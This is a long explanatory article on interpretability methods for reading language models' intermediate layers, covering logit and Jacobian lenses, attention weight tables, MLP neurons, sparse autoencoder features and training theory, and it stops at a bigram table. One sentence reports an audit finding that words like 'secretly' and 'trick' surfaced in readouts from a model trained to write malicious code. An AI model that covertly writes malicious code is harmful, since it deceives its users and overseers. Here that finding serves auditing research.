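# Reading the intermediate layers of language models as relations between tokens

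## How a language model stores text as vectors, and three ways to relate them to tokens

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the start of a passage, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, a chatbot's software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage, runs the network again, and repeats. Nearly all of today's large language models use a design called the transformer.

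A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, updates the vector in a series of layers, and converts the final vector into scores for tokens. Interpretability researchers want to know what the intermediate vectors mean. People can directly read only the tokens, so researchers often describe the vectors in terms of tokens. They can do this in at least three ways, each involving a different claim about the network.

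### One prompt, from tokens to a prediction

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". A person would probably think of a spider before answering, yet the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

First, a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens. Tokenizers split some words into pieces, but this example treats every word as one token, which gives eleven positions. For each token, the model looks up a vector in its embedding matrix, W_E, a table with one row of trained numbers per vocabulary entry. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 50,257 entries and 1,600 numbers in each row, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. GPT-2 then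 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Some other models encode position during the attention step instead.

Each position has its own residual stream, a running sum that starts as the embedding and to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it computes nothing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it. Its value at one position after layer l is a hidden state, h_l.

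A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the information at each position separately. Each part takes its input from a copy of the stream's vector, which a normalisation step first rescales to keep training stable. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual methods. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a trained weight and adds a trained offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and other models use, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

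An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. At the last position, "is", each head compares the vector there with the vector at every position up to and including its own, and gets one number from each comparison. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive fractions adding up to 1, converts these numbers into attention weights. The head then multiplies a transformed copy of each position's vector by that position's weight, adds up the results, and writes the sum into the stream at "is". If "webs" gets a weight of 0.7 and "animal" 0.3, the head writes a 70:30 blend of the transformed vectors from those two positions.

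Two products of trained weight matrices determine what an attention head does. The QK (query-key) matrix determines which positions the head attends to. It takes two hidden states and returns the score for the pair. The OV (output-value) matrix determines what the head copies. It takes the hidden state at the attended position and returns the vector that the head adds at the destination. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, so one can freeze the attention weights and study only what a head moves. After the first layer, both matrices act on hidden states that include everything earlier layers have added, rather than on token embeddings alone.

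The MLP has no access to other positions. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the "neurons"), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common view in which each neuron pairs a pattern detector with a fixed vector, and adds more of that vector when the hidden state matches the pattern more closely.

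The whole layer then comes to

`h_(l+1) = h_l + attention + MLP`

where, in the standard arrangement, the MLP's input already includes what attention has just added. After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax makes probabilities of them:

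`next-token probabilities = softmax(W_U norm(h))`

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² (about 7.4) times as probable. The model produces a probability distribution at every position, but uses only the one at "is" to continue the prompt.

A single running sum is still standard, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a residual stream widened into several parallel ones. The update becomes X_(l+1) = B X_l + C F(A X_l), where X stacks the streams, A blends them into one input for the layer F, C spreads the layer's output back over them, and B mixes the streams with one another. Peng, Rai and colleagues point out in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream. These techniques therefore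 do not carry over directly to such models.

### Why the middle is hard to read

The first vector at a position is, apart from any position information, a row of the token embedding table, so we can look up its token. The last vector also has a fixed interpretation, because the model multiplies it by W_U to make its prediction. The model has no built-in mapping to tokens for the layers in between. Training scores only the final prediction, so it puts no direct pressure on intermediate hidden states to resemble tokens.

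The architecture does not guarantee that all layers use the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. The 500th number in a hidden state therefore need not mean anything on its own. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical network that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but applies a new rotation to its vectors at every layer. Multiplying a vector from the middle of that network by the output matrix would give gibberish.

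Two features of real transformers work against this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a model can easily learn to keep the same coordinates. Weight decay, the usual training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are decent reasons to expect shared coordinates, but they fall well short of proving that any particular model has them. The same post also reports an abrupt change after GPT-2's first layer, which these reasons would not lead us to expect.

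The hidden state at "is" also has to carry whatever the model needs from the ten tokens before it. Elhage and colleagues believe that whole subspaces (groups of directions) of the stream often hold information about tokens other than the one at the position, which is partly why they avoid the common term "embeddings" for hidden states. They also point out that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream and about as many have yet to read from it, so their contributions must overlap.

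People still try to read the intermediate layers because they may contain information that the output leaves out. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers who build language models into larger systems and use interpretability methods to debug them, diagnose failures and decide how to compress a model for small devices. A confident but wrong explanation leads such an engineer to a wrong decision about the system. Others want to check reasoning that a model does not write down, such as whether it used the concept of a spider to reach the answer "8". Auditors want to find signs of harmful tendencies. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in readouts from a model whose training had disposed it to write malicious code.

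### Three readings of the same sentence

The *position reading* is the assumption that the vector at position i still stands for input token i, so that attention between two positions relates the two tokens. Suppose that at the position of "webs", a head in a middle layer puts most of its weight on "animal". On this reading, the model has linked webs to the animal that spins them. In the typical case Abdelhalim and colleagues give, "Labradoodle" attends to "dog", and a researcher concludes that the head captures the relation between a breed and the kind of animal it belongs to.

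They find that this conclusion rests on two assumptions. The first, which they call token continuity, is that the representation at a position deep in the network still corresponds to the input word at that position. The second is that attention weights show where information flows. This can fail even if token continuity holds, because a head may give a large weight to a position but extract only a tiny vector from it, so almost no information moves. Ferrando and colleagues cite work that found this pattern for full stops, commas and special marker tokens.

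The *vocabulary reading* interprets a hidden state from the middle of the network by converting it into a score for each token in the vocabulary and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. The simplest conversion, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalisation and W_U directly to the hidden state. The newer Jacobian lens first accounts for the average effect of the later layers. For the web-spinning prompt, the Jacobian lens ranked "spider" highly in the middle layers. Under this reading, "spider" is an intermediate concept, one that the model must work out to reach its answer but that appears in neither the input nor the output.

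Ferrando and colleagues motivate this approach by noting that a model connects to the vocabulary at two points, W_E and W_U, so tokens are a sensible unit for decoding what lies between. The additive structure also helps because, leaving aside the final normalisation, the logits are a sum of contributions from the original embedding, each attention head and each MLP. It therefore makes sense to ask how much any single component adds directly to the score of "8". The sum does not, however, show what a component writes for later layers to use.

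The *association reading* treats weights or vectors as a record of how strongly pairs of tokens go together in text. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of "bird" and "flew", and "country" and "capital". For the prompt, the explanation would be that training text often puts "webs" near "spider" and "spider" near "legs", that the weights store the strength of these associations, and that the model combines them to reach its answer. Elhage and colleagues describe the very simple case of a model with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can base its prediction only on the current token, so at best it can approximate bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token directly follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

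### Where the readings come apart

At the last layer, the vocabulary reading is true by construction, because the model uses the vector as a list of scores. The position reading is doubtful there, because the final hidden state at "spins" predicts the next word, and any information it retains about "spins" is incidental to that prediction. The reverse could happen in the imaginary rotating network, where hidden states could perfectly preserve the identity of their own tokens even though applying W_U to them gave meaningless scores.

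It is harder to tell whether a readout reflects a concept the model has worked out or only an association. The spider prompt is not an ideal test because "webs" and "spider" often appear together in ordinary text, so a readout of "spider" could be the answer to "which animal?" or just an association with "webs". Arithmetic separates the two better. When Claude Opus 4.5 read "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 reaching the top of the list at successively later layers. How often "42" appears near those particular symbols is unlikely to explain this, so the vocabulary reading fits this case better than the association reading.

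The reverse can also happen. A claim about weights applies to every input, while a hidden state belongs to a single run. The weights in a model's first layers might strongly link "country" and "capital" even if the hidden states in its deeper layers match no token.

### What would count as evidence

The position reading requires hidden states to stay tied to their own tokens as depth increases, and attention maps to stop looking meaningful when that tie is broken. Abdelhalim and colleagues tested both requirements. By the middle layers, the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) between a token's hidden state and its original embedding had dropped substantially. The attention maps still looked linguistically structured when they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions. The shuffling result is stronger evidence against the position reading,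 because plausible-looking maps are what usually persuade people of it. The drop in similarity is weaker evidence, because later layers may have added other information or changed the coordinates while leaving the token's identity recoverable.

A sensible word at the top of a readout does not establish the vocabulary reading either. Ferrando and colleagues observe that one can regard W_U as a probe, a classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state, with one class per token. An accurate probe shows that the vector and the property are correlated, but testing whether the model uses the property requires an intervention. In the spider case, the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the hidden states with "ant" and let the run continue, and the top answer changed from "8" to "6". If the "spider" component had only reflected the word "webs" and the model had not used it, the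 answer would have stayed "8".

Testing the association reading requires predicting a model's weights from counts in the training text and comparing the prediction with the weights that training produces. Im and colleagues derived such a prediction and tested it on a small attention-only model and on Pythia-1.4B, an open research model with public snapshots from throughout its training. The prediction matched the weights very closely early in training, but the weights later drifted away from it, starting in the earlier layers. The evidence for the association reading is therefore strongest for models that have barely begun training.

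## What the weights say when multiplied out into token-by-token tables

On the association reading, a model's weights record which tokens go together. In the simplest transformers, researchers can check this by matrix multiplication, which turns an attention head's weights into two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues derived these tables in 2021 for models with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. Others have since made similar tables for full-sized models, where the multiplication is just as easy but the meaning of the result is much less clear.

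### Two tables for each attention head

Start with a model that has one attention layer and no MLP, and set normalisation aside. The vectors here are rows, as in Ferrando and colleagues. (Elhage and colleagues use columns, which reverses the order of the products.) Let e_i be the row of W_E that belongs to token i. When i is the current token and j an earlier one, the head's score for the pair is e_i W_QK e_j^T, up to a constant factor. Computing every pair at once gives the QK table:

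`W_E W_QK W_E^T`

Row i shows which earlier tokens the head attends to most when i is the current token. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the softmax normalizes the scores for each current token separately. Adding 5 to every entry in a row would not change the attention weights.

When the head attends to token j, it adds e_j W_OV to the residual stream, scaled by the attention weight, and W_U turns that addition into logits. The OV table collects these effects:

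`W_E W_OV W_U`

Row j gives the amount by which attending to j raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. If a_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, the model's complete output at position i is

`logits = e_i W_U + sum over heads and positions j of a_ij e_j W_OV W_U`

The first term is the bigram table of a model with no layers. This formula is exact. Adding normalisation back to a one-layer model changes the formula little, because one can normalise every row of W_E in advance, and the final normalisation, apart from fixed steps that fold into W_U, multiplies all the contributions at a position by the same number. Omitting position matters more. The models Elhage and colleagues trained add position information just before computing the attention scores, so the QK table leaves it out, but a few of their heads attend mainly by position, for example to the previous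 token.

### A head with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). The unembedding is tied, which means that the model reuses the same vectors for output (W_U = W_E^T), and the head's OV matrix swaps the two coordinates. Attending to A then writes (0, 1) into the stream. The dot products of (0, 1) with A, B and C are 0, 1 and 1, which is the first row of the OV table:

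| Attended token | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the head gives A three quarters of its attention and B one quarter, it adds 0.25 to A's logit, 0.75 to B's and 1 to C's.

The three-by-three table has rank 2, so two of its rows determine the third. The row for C is the sum of the other two because the vector for C is the sum of the other two vectors. No choice of OV matrix could change what C promotes without also changing the row for A or B. C also ranks first or joint first in every row because its output vector is longer than the others and overlaps with both, not because the head treats it specially. In a real model, a token with a large output vector can also rank at the top of many lists for this reason alone.

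### What the tables showed in small models

Together the two tables describe skip-trigrams, Elhage and colleagues' term for an earlier token, the current token, and the next token whose probability changes. In one of their examples, the current token is "K", the head attends back to "Israel", and the logit of "nes" goes up. "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

Splitting the work between two tables also causes predictable errors. The QK table relates the earlier token to the current one, and the OV table relates the earlier token to the next one, but neither table relates all three. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their models' weights. This is good evidence that the tables capture the mechanism,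 since one would hardly have predicted "at mind" from a loose description of what the model had learned.

Most heads in these models copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's probability. To measure this without reading billions of entries, the researchers looked at the OV table's eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a weighted group of tokens that raises its own logits, and a random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads in one model were significantly copying. This summary can mislead, because a table with only positive eigenvalues may still lower some tokens' logits when the head attends to those tokens. The swapping head above has eigenvalues 3, −1 and 0, a mix that fits a head that promotes C when it attends to C but does not promote A when it attends to A.

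### Two and a half billion entries, but few independent facts

GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives each head an OV table with about 2.5 billion entries. Everything a head moves passes through a vector of 64 numbers, so the table's rank is at most 64. Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same 64 or fewer rows, and the entries can't be treated as 2.5 billion separately learned associations.

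Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. In the smallest GPT-2, whose residual stream is 768 numbers wide, an OV matrix is the product of a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix. Together these contain 98,304 trained numbers, about one for every 25,000 table entries. The rest of the table comes from the embeddings, which all the heads share. If "country" and "nation" have similar embeddings, a head that promotes "capital" after one will promote it after the other, whether or not the training text supports both links.

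A low-rank table can still look varied. If 50,000 token vectors of equal length are spread around a circle, and a head copies its input unchanged, each entry is proportional to the cosine of the angle between two tokens. Every token then has the highest entry in its own row, so the top entries cover 50,000 different tokens even though the table has rank 2. A varied list of top pairs is therefore weak evidence that the head stores many separate facts.

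### What breaks the tables in larger models

In a model with a second attention layer, the heads in that layer receive input that includes the output of earlier heads. The hidden state at a position is then no longer a row of W_E, and the direct QK table covers only part of the attention score. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to whether the earlier head's output affects the later head's query vectors, the key vectors they are compared with, or the value vectors the head copies.

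Induction heads, which continue repeated text, depend on the keys. Suppose a passage contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again. A first-layer head has already copied information about the first "Mr" into the position of "Dursley". At the second "Mr", the induction head finds that information, attends to "Dursley" and predicts it. If W_OV' is the OV matrix of the first-layer head, the part of the score that does this work is

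`W_E W_QK (W_E W_OV')^T`

This is still a table of token pairs, but it relates the current token to the token before the attended one. The direct table's entry for "Mr" and "Dursley" does not explain the attention between them. The heads also worked on random sequences of tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about token pairs could not help.

One can write out a separate table for every such path, but the number of paths grows quickly. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16 heads, which makes 384 heads and 70,656 pairs in which one head could read from another. It is also easy to mismeasure which pairs matter. Elhage and colleagues later reported that their software had sped up the calculation with a shortcut that is valid for eigenvalues but not for the matrix norm they wanted. The faulty measure happened to respond strongly to the induction pattern and filtered out other connections.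 The corrected diagram shows more interaction between heads, including two induction heads that also use information from a head attending to the last several tokens.

MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, are a more serious obstacle. They apply a nonlinear function between their two matrices, so no single table can connect their input tokens to their output tokens. Multiplying W_E by the first matrix shows how much each token's embedding excites a neuron, and multiplying the second matrix by W_U shows which tokens the neuron promotes. But how strongly the neuron fires depends on the whole hidden state. Normalisation also matters more in deep models, because each layer rescales its input by an amount that varies with the text, which makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

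### MLP neurons as memories

Researchers who wanted to read MLPs in terms of tokens therefore worked on one side of the nonlinearity at a time. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) described each neuron as a memory whose key is the vector in the first matrix that detects a pattern, and whose value is the vector from the second matrix that the neuron writes.

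"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, it collected the 25 passages from the training text that activated the key most. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of these passages and found at least one for every key. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly responded to surface features such as a shared last word, while later keys responded more to topics. The three-passage rule was meant to exclude coincidences, but annotators asked to find patterns are likely to find some anyway. Giving them random passages as well would have shown how many patterns they find by chance.

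To read the values as vocabulary, the researchers multiplied each one by the output matrix and checked whether its top token was the word that followed in the passage that most activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a token picked uniformly at random. That is almost 9,000 times chance, but a baseline that guessed common words more often would have been fairer, because "the" alone makes up several percent of English text and a uniform draw hardly ever picks it. Even among the 100 values with the most confident predictions, only 46 predicted a token that followed at least one of the corresponding key's 50 strongest passages.

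Single neurons are also a poor guide to what a layer does as a whole. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any neuron.

The follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), treated each neuron's contribution as an update to a running distribution over tokens. Many of these updates promoted groups of tokens that people could recognise as a concept. The researchers used the updates to control GPT-2's predictions and cut the toxicity of its text by almost 50%. This is stronger evidence than a readable list of tokens, because the updates had roughly the effects that their lists suggested.

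### Reading every weight as tokens

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the approach to all the weights of GPT-2, including attention heads in deep layers. In GPT-2 medium, they found one head that links "on" to "behalf" and "under" to "regime", and another that links a word's first letter to its ending, as in "G" and "vernment".

To express a deep head's calculation in terms of tokens, one must convert hidden states into token scores and back without loss, which requires an exact inverse of the embedding matrix. Such an inverse exists, but it works badly when only the highest-scoring tokens are kept, as they must be for a person to read the results. With the top 1,000 tokens kept, products calculated in token space had a similarity of only 0.10 to the true ones. Dar and colleagues instead chose the transpose of the embedding matrix, which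 raised the similarity to 0.83, although it is mathematically wrong unless the embeddings happen to be evenly spread. The exact inverse was more accurate for much longer lists. The transpose is therefore a reasonable choice for short lists, but the resulting tables do not exactly restate the model's computation.

They judged most of the lists by eye and picked the heads they showed by hand. For MLP neurons, they drew examples at random from the roughly 5% of key-value pairs whose top-100 token lists overlapped by at least 15%. The key and value in these examples seem to concern the same topic, as expected when pairs are selected for overlap.

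They also ran tests that depend less on judgement. Keys and values from the same neuron shared more top tokens than pairs shuffled within a layer. This shows that a neuron's key and value are related, but vectors that point in similar directions would share top entries under almost any projection, including a meaningless one.

A comparison between models is more convincing. The researchers compared weights to match the layers of BERT models (an older kind of transformer that fills in missing words) trained from different random starting points. The matches looked random when they used the raw weights, but after they projected the weights onto the shared vocabulary, each layer tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other model. The vocabulary is the main thing these models have in common, so the projection must have recovered something real.

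Two further experiments had more mixed results. When Dar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on movie reviews, the changes in many weights projected to words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The exceptions were the MLP values and the attention output weights, even though these write to the residual stream, so projecting them to the vocabulary ought to work best. The researchers also tried using token space to connect the lower layers of one GPT-2 model to the top layers of another, without any training. In 3 of 11 runs, the combined model classified reviews with about 70% accuracy. In the other eight, it did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

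### From neurons to features

These studies are now mostly of historical interest, although projecting weights onto the vocabulary remains common. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists this projection as a tool for heads, neurons and features. According to the survey, the method's main limitation is that it assumes intermediate vectors share a space with the output vocabulary.

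These features usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers adopted SAEs because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that SAEs may improve interpretability less than researchers hoped.

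SAE features also let researchers count how often projection works across thousands of vectors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) projected features of Google's Gemma-2 models onto the output vocabulary, and about 24% passed its test for a semantically related set of tokens. The rate was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The output projection missed a group of early features that recognise particular input tokens. These were revealed by taking the vector each feature uses to read from the stream and projecting it onto the input embeddings.

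A vector can have a clear function without decoding to a recognizable set of tokens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a transformer whose MLP units had to switch decisively on or off. Most units became selective detectors, but only about half had outputs that decoded to a vocabulary category. In the middle layers, projecting the units' outputs directly through the unembedding gave nothing readable.

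### Taking the output matrix apart

Reading W_U requires no assumption about shared coordinates, because the model itself multiplies its last hidden state by this matrix. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analyses W_U alone, using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ordered by how strongly it amplifies them. Each direction in the hidden state comes with a score for every token, so one can list the tokens the model favours when its last hidden state points that way. The analysis takes five lines of code and doesn't require running the model.

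Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens for the first 30 directions in three open models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the first direction favoured punctuation and common function words. In Gemma-2-2B, the most tightly clustered direction favoured spellings with the long s used in printing before the nineteenth century. Several directions in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B favoured Korean characters, and some contained vocabulary that Miyashita considered unfit to print. That vocabulary was present before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Miyashita recommends running the analysis as a safety check before every release.

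The clusters are real properties of the matrix, but several of the conclusions are stronger than the method supports. A singular vector's sign is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both the token scores and the matching hidden direction leaves the matrix unchanged. The published code lists only the highest-scoring tokens, so it shows one end of each direction, and which end depends on the software's internal conventions. The paper's cluster score measures how similar the tokens' vectors are, but tokens chosen for scoring highly along one direction will tend to have similar vectors anyway, so the scores need a baseline.

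Some of the labels are loose, too. One GPT-OSS direction contains "auditor", "evangel", "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot", and Miyashita suggests that it encodes authority, legitimacy and their subversion, but people can find a theme in most lists of 20 words. The archaic spellings in Gemma might mean that Google trained it on many old books, as Miyashita infers. But rare tokens can also end up with similar output vectors because training seldom separates them, and we can't tell from the matrix alone which explanation is right. A cluster of offensive words also doesn't mean that the model tends to use them, because that depends on whether its hidden states ever point in that direction.

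*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) replaces the singular vectors with a sparse dictionary learned from the rows of W_U. It uses the dictionary to break down individual logit-lens scores, which ties the patterns in the matrix to hidden states the model produces.

### What direct projection leaves out

A vector written in layer 5 affects the output by two routes. It stays in the residual stream until W_U maps it to logits, and later layers also use it to compute their own outputs. Multiplying the vector by W_U covers only the first route. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Query Lens* that this is why so many features seem meaningless under direct projection.

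Their correction uses Jacobians, matrices that describe how a small change in a component's input changes its output. If v is the feature's vector and J_k the Jacobian of the kth later component, then to first order the effect on the logits is

`v (I + J_1)(I + J_2) … (I + J_n) W_U`

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged. Direct projection keeps only the term with nothing but identities between v and W_U, which equals v W_U, and drops every term that contains a J.

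In the three-token vocabulary, a feature that writes (1, 0) directly promotes A and C by 1 each and leaves B at 0. If a later component responds by adding (−1, 2), the stream then contains (0, 2), which promotes B and C by 2 each and leaves A at 0. Projecting the feature directly would therefore list A and miss B.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on SAE features from four small models. To test the output side, they forced a feature to be active after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", recorded the 25 tokens whose rank rose most, and counted how many of them appeared in each method's top 25 list. To test the input side, they counted how often the tokens that most activated a feature in real sentences appeared in the list. The table gives the average percentage found.

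| Model | Outputs, direct projection | Outputs, Query Lens | Inputs, direct projection | Inputs, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1 | 10.6 | 0.7 | 21.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 21.7 |

The input results support the argument well. Comparing a feature's reading vector directly with the token embeddings found almost nothing in three of the models, and including the layers in between helped a great deal. The improvement on outputs is small. For GPT-2 Small, Query Lens found about four of the 25 promoted tokens instead of three, and for Qwen the confidence intervals overlap. Either the first-order approximation misses most of what happens when a feature is strongly active, or a list of 25 tokens is a poor summary of a feature's effect. GPT-5-nano also rated the Query Lens lists as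 having a clearer theme, but this doesn't show that they are accurate.

Lee and colleagues then propose that each later layer reads features through its own small set of directions. As evidence, they approximated layers' responses with low-rank matrices and found that matrices for the same destination layer overlapped more than those for different destination layers. But by the paper's definitions, this overlap concerns the directions in which a layer writes its response, and a layer's responses could share those directions regardless of how it reads its input.

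Query Lens also lacks the main convenience of reading weights. The Jacobians depend on the hidden states, so one has to run the model on some text to compute them.

### What a weight could do and what it does

Weight tables require no text and little compute, and they can reveal behaviour that no test prompt happened to trigger. However, their entries show only possible effects. An OV table may link "country" strongly to "capital", but the link has no effect unless the head attends to "country". A missing entry also does not mean that the model lacks the association. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a weight of zero for some pair because another head already handles that pair.

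Recent work on attention heads therefore uses data again. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses the queries and keys themselves to split a head's query-key space into a few interpretable parts, some of which match categories of meaning. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting how a head behaves across a large range of text.

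The other weakness of published tables is that they show selected entries from selected heads. The top 50 entries of a GPT-2 OV table are about one in every 50 million, and a matrix that large will contain some pairs that look meaningful even if most do not. Showing only the best few of 384 heads makes the weights look more meaningful still. Elhage and colleagues reduced this problem by releasing the largest entries for whole models alongside their chosen examples. A stricter test would draw heads at random, mix their lists with lists from scrambled weights, and ask judges to say what each head does without knowing which lists are real.

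## What the theory of training predicts about token associations

Predicting a model's weights from counts in its training text is a harder test of whether the weights represent token associations than searching a weight table for sensible pairs, because every entry has to be predicted in advance. Researchers derived such predictions for word vectors in 2014, for simplified transformers in 2023, and in 2026 for attention-only transformers whose weights are all trained together on ordinary prose.

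### Word vectors as compressed counts

The program word2vec learns a vector for each word from pairs of words that occur near each other. It keeps two vectors per word, one for when the word is in focus and one for when it is a neighbour. Training raises the dot product of each pair found in the text and lowers that of k randomly drawn pairs. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process ends. If every dot product could settle independently of the others, word w and neighbour c would reach

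`w · c = log( P(w,c) / (P(w) P(c)) ) − log k`

The first term on the right is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), the log of the ratio between how often the two words occur together and how often they would by chance. A pair that occurs together eight times as often as chance has a PMI of log 8, or about 2.1. Multiplying the two sets of vectors therefore rebuilds a table of co-occurrence statistics.

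In practice, training can't set each dot product independently. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so vectors of at most 1,000 numbers each had to fit 36 billion dot products. The trained vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 6% to 39%, depending on the settings.

Word2vec's vectors solved more grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", than a simplified PMI table that came closer to the optimum. The table came within 0.0001% of the optimum but, with k = 1, solved 45% of the analogies, while the vectors solved 59%. Levy and Goldberg suspect that word2vec does better because its training gives frequent pairs more influence.

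*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to models that predict the next token.

### Weight matrices as memories

A transformer also has weight matrices between its input and output vectors. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat each of these matrices as an associative memory. Let u_i be the vector of input token i and v_j the vector of output token j, both written as columns. A matrix that stores associations of strength α_ij is then

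`W = sum over i and j of α_ij v_j u_i^T`

Multiplying W by u_i and taking the dot product with v_j gives α_ij, plus interference from the other stored pairs. The interference disappears if the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Random vectors of d numbers come close, with typical dot products of about 1/√d.

Gradient descent produces matrices of this form if the token vectors stay fixed. Each update adds multiples of v_j u_i^T in proportion to the difference between how often j actually follows i and the probability the model assigns to it, so the updates stop when the two are equal.

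Bietti and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences of characters. Most characters followed one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare. In each sequence, a few "trigger" characters always had the same successor, newly drawn for that sequence, so the model could predict it only by using earlier parts of the sequence, which takes an induction head. The model learned the Shakespeare frequencies quickly and the induction head more slowly. Within the induction head, the output matrix had to learn first, while attention was still spread almost evenly, before the QK matrices could learn where to attend.

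Late in training, the matrices drifted slightly from the predicted memories. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the matrix storing the Shakespeare frequencies had begun to use signals from the induction head as well.

This setup is an easy case for the theory because the vectors had 128 dimensions, enough for each of the 65 characters to have its own perpendicular direction. The largest GPT-2 has about 30 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its tokens can't all have perpendicular directions. A linear memory also can't store an association with a combination of tokens, because its response to "France" plus "capital" is the sum of its responses to each word. Bietti and colleagues note that these cases need a nonlinear component, such as an MLP.

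### Three statistics of a corpus

Im and colleagues use three statistics of the training text to describe a transformer's weights early in training. Their theory covers a transformer with attention layers and no MLPs, whose weights start at or near zero. It doesn't require freezing parts of the model or training on artificial text.

The *bigram mapping* B measures how much more often token j directly follows token i than it would if every token were equally likely:

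`B_ij = P(i) P(j|i) − P(i)/V`

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and P(i) is the share of training examples in which i is the current token. The text "the cat the dog" gives three examples: "the" followed by "cat", "cat" followed by "the", and "the" followed by "dog". P(the) is therefore 2/3 and P(cat) is 1/3.

| Current token | Next: the | Next: cat | Next: dog |
|---|---|---|---|
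| the | −2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| cat | 2/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

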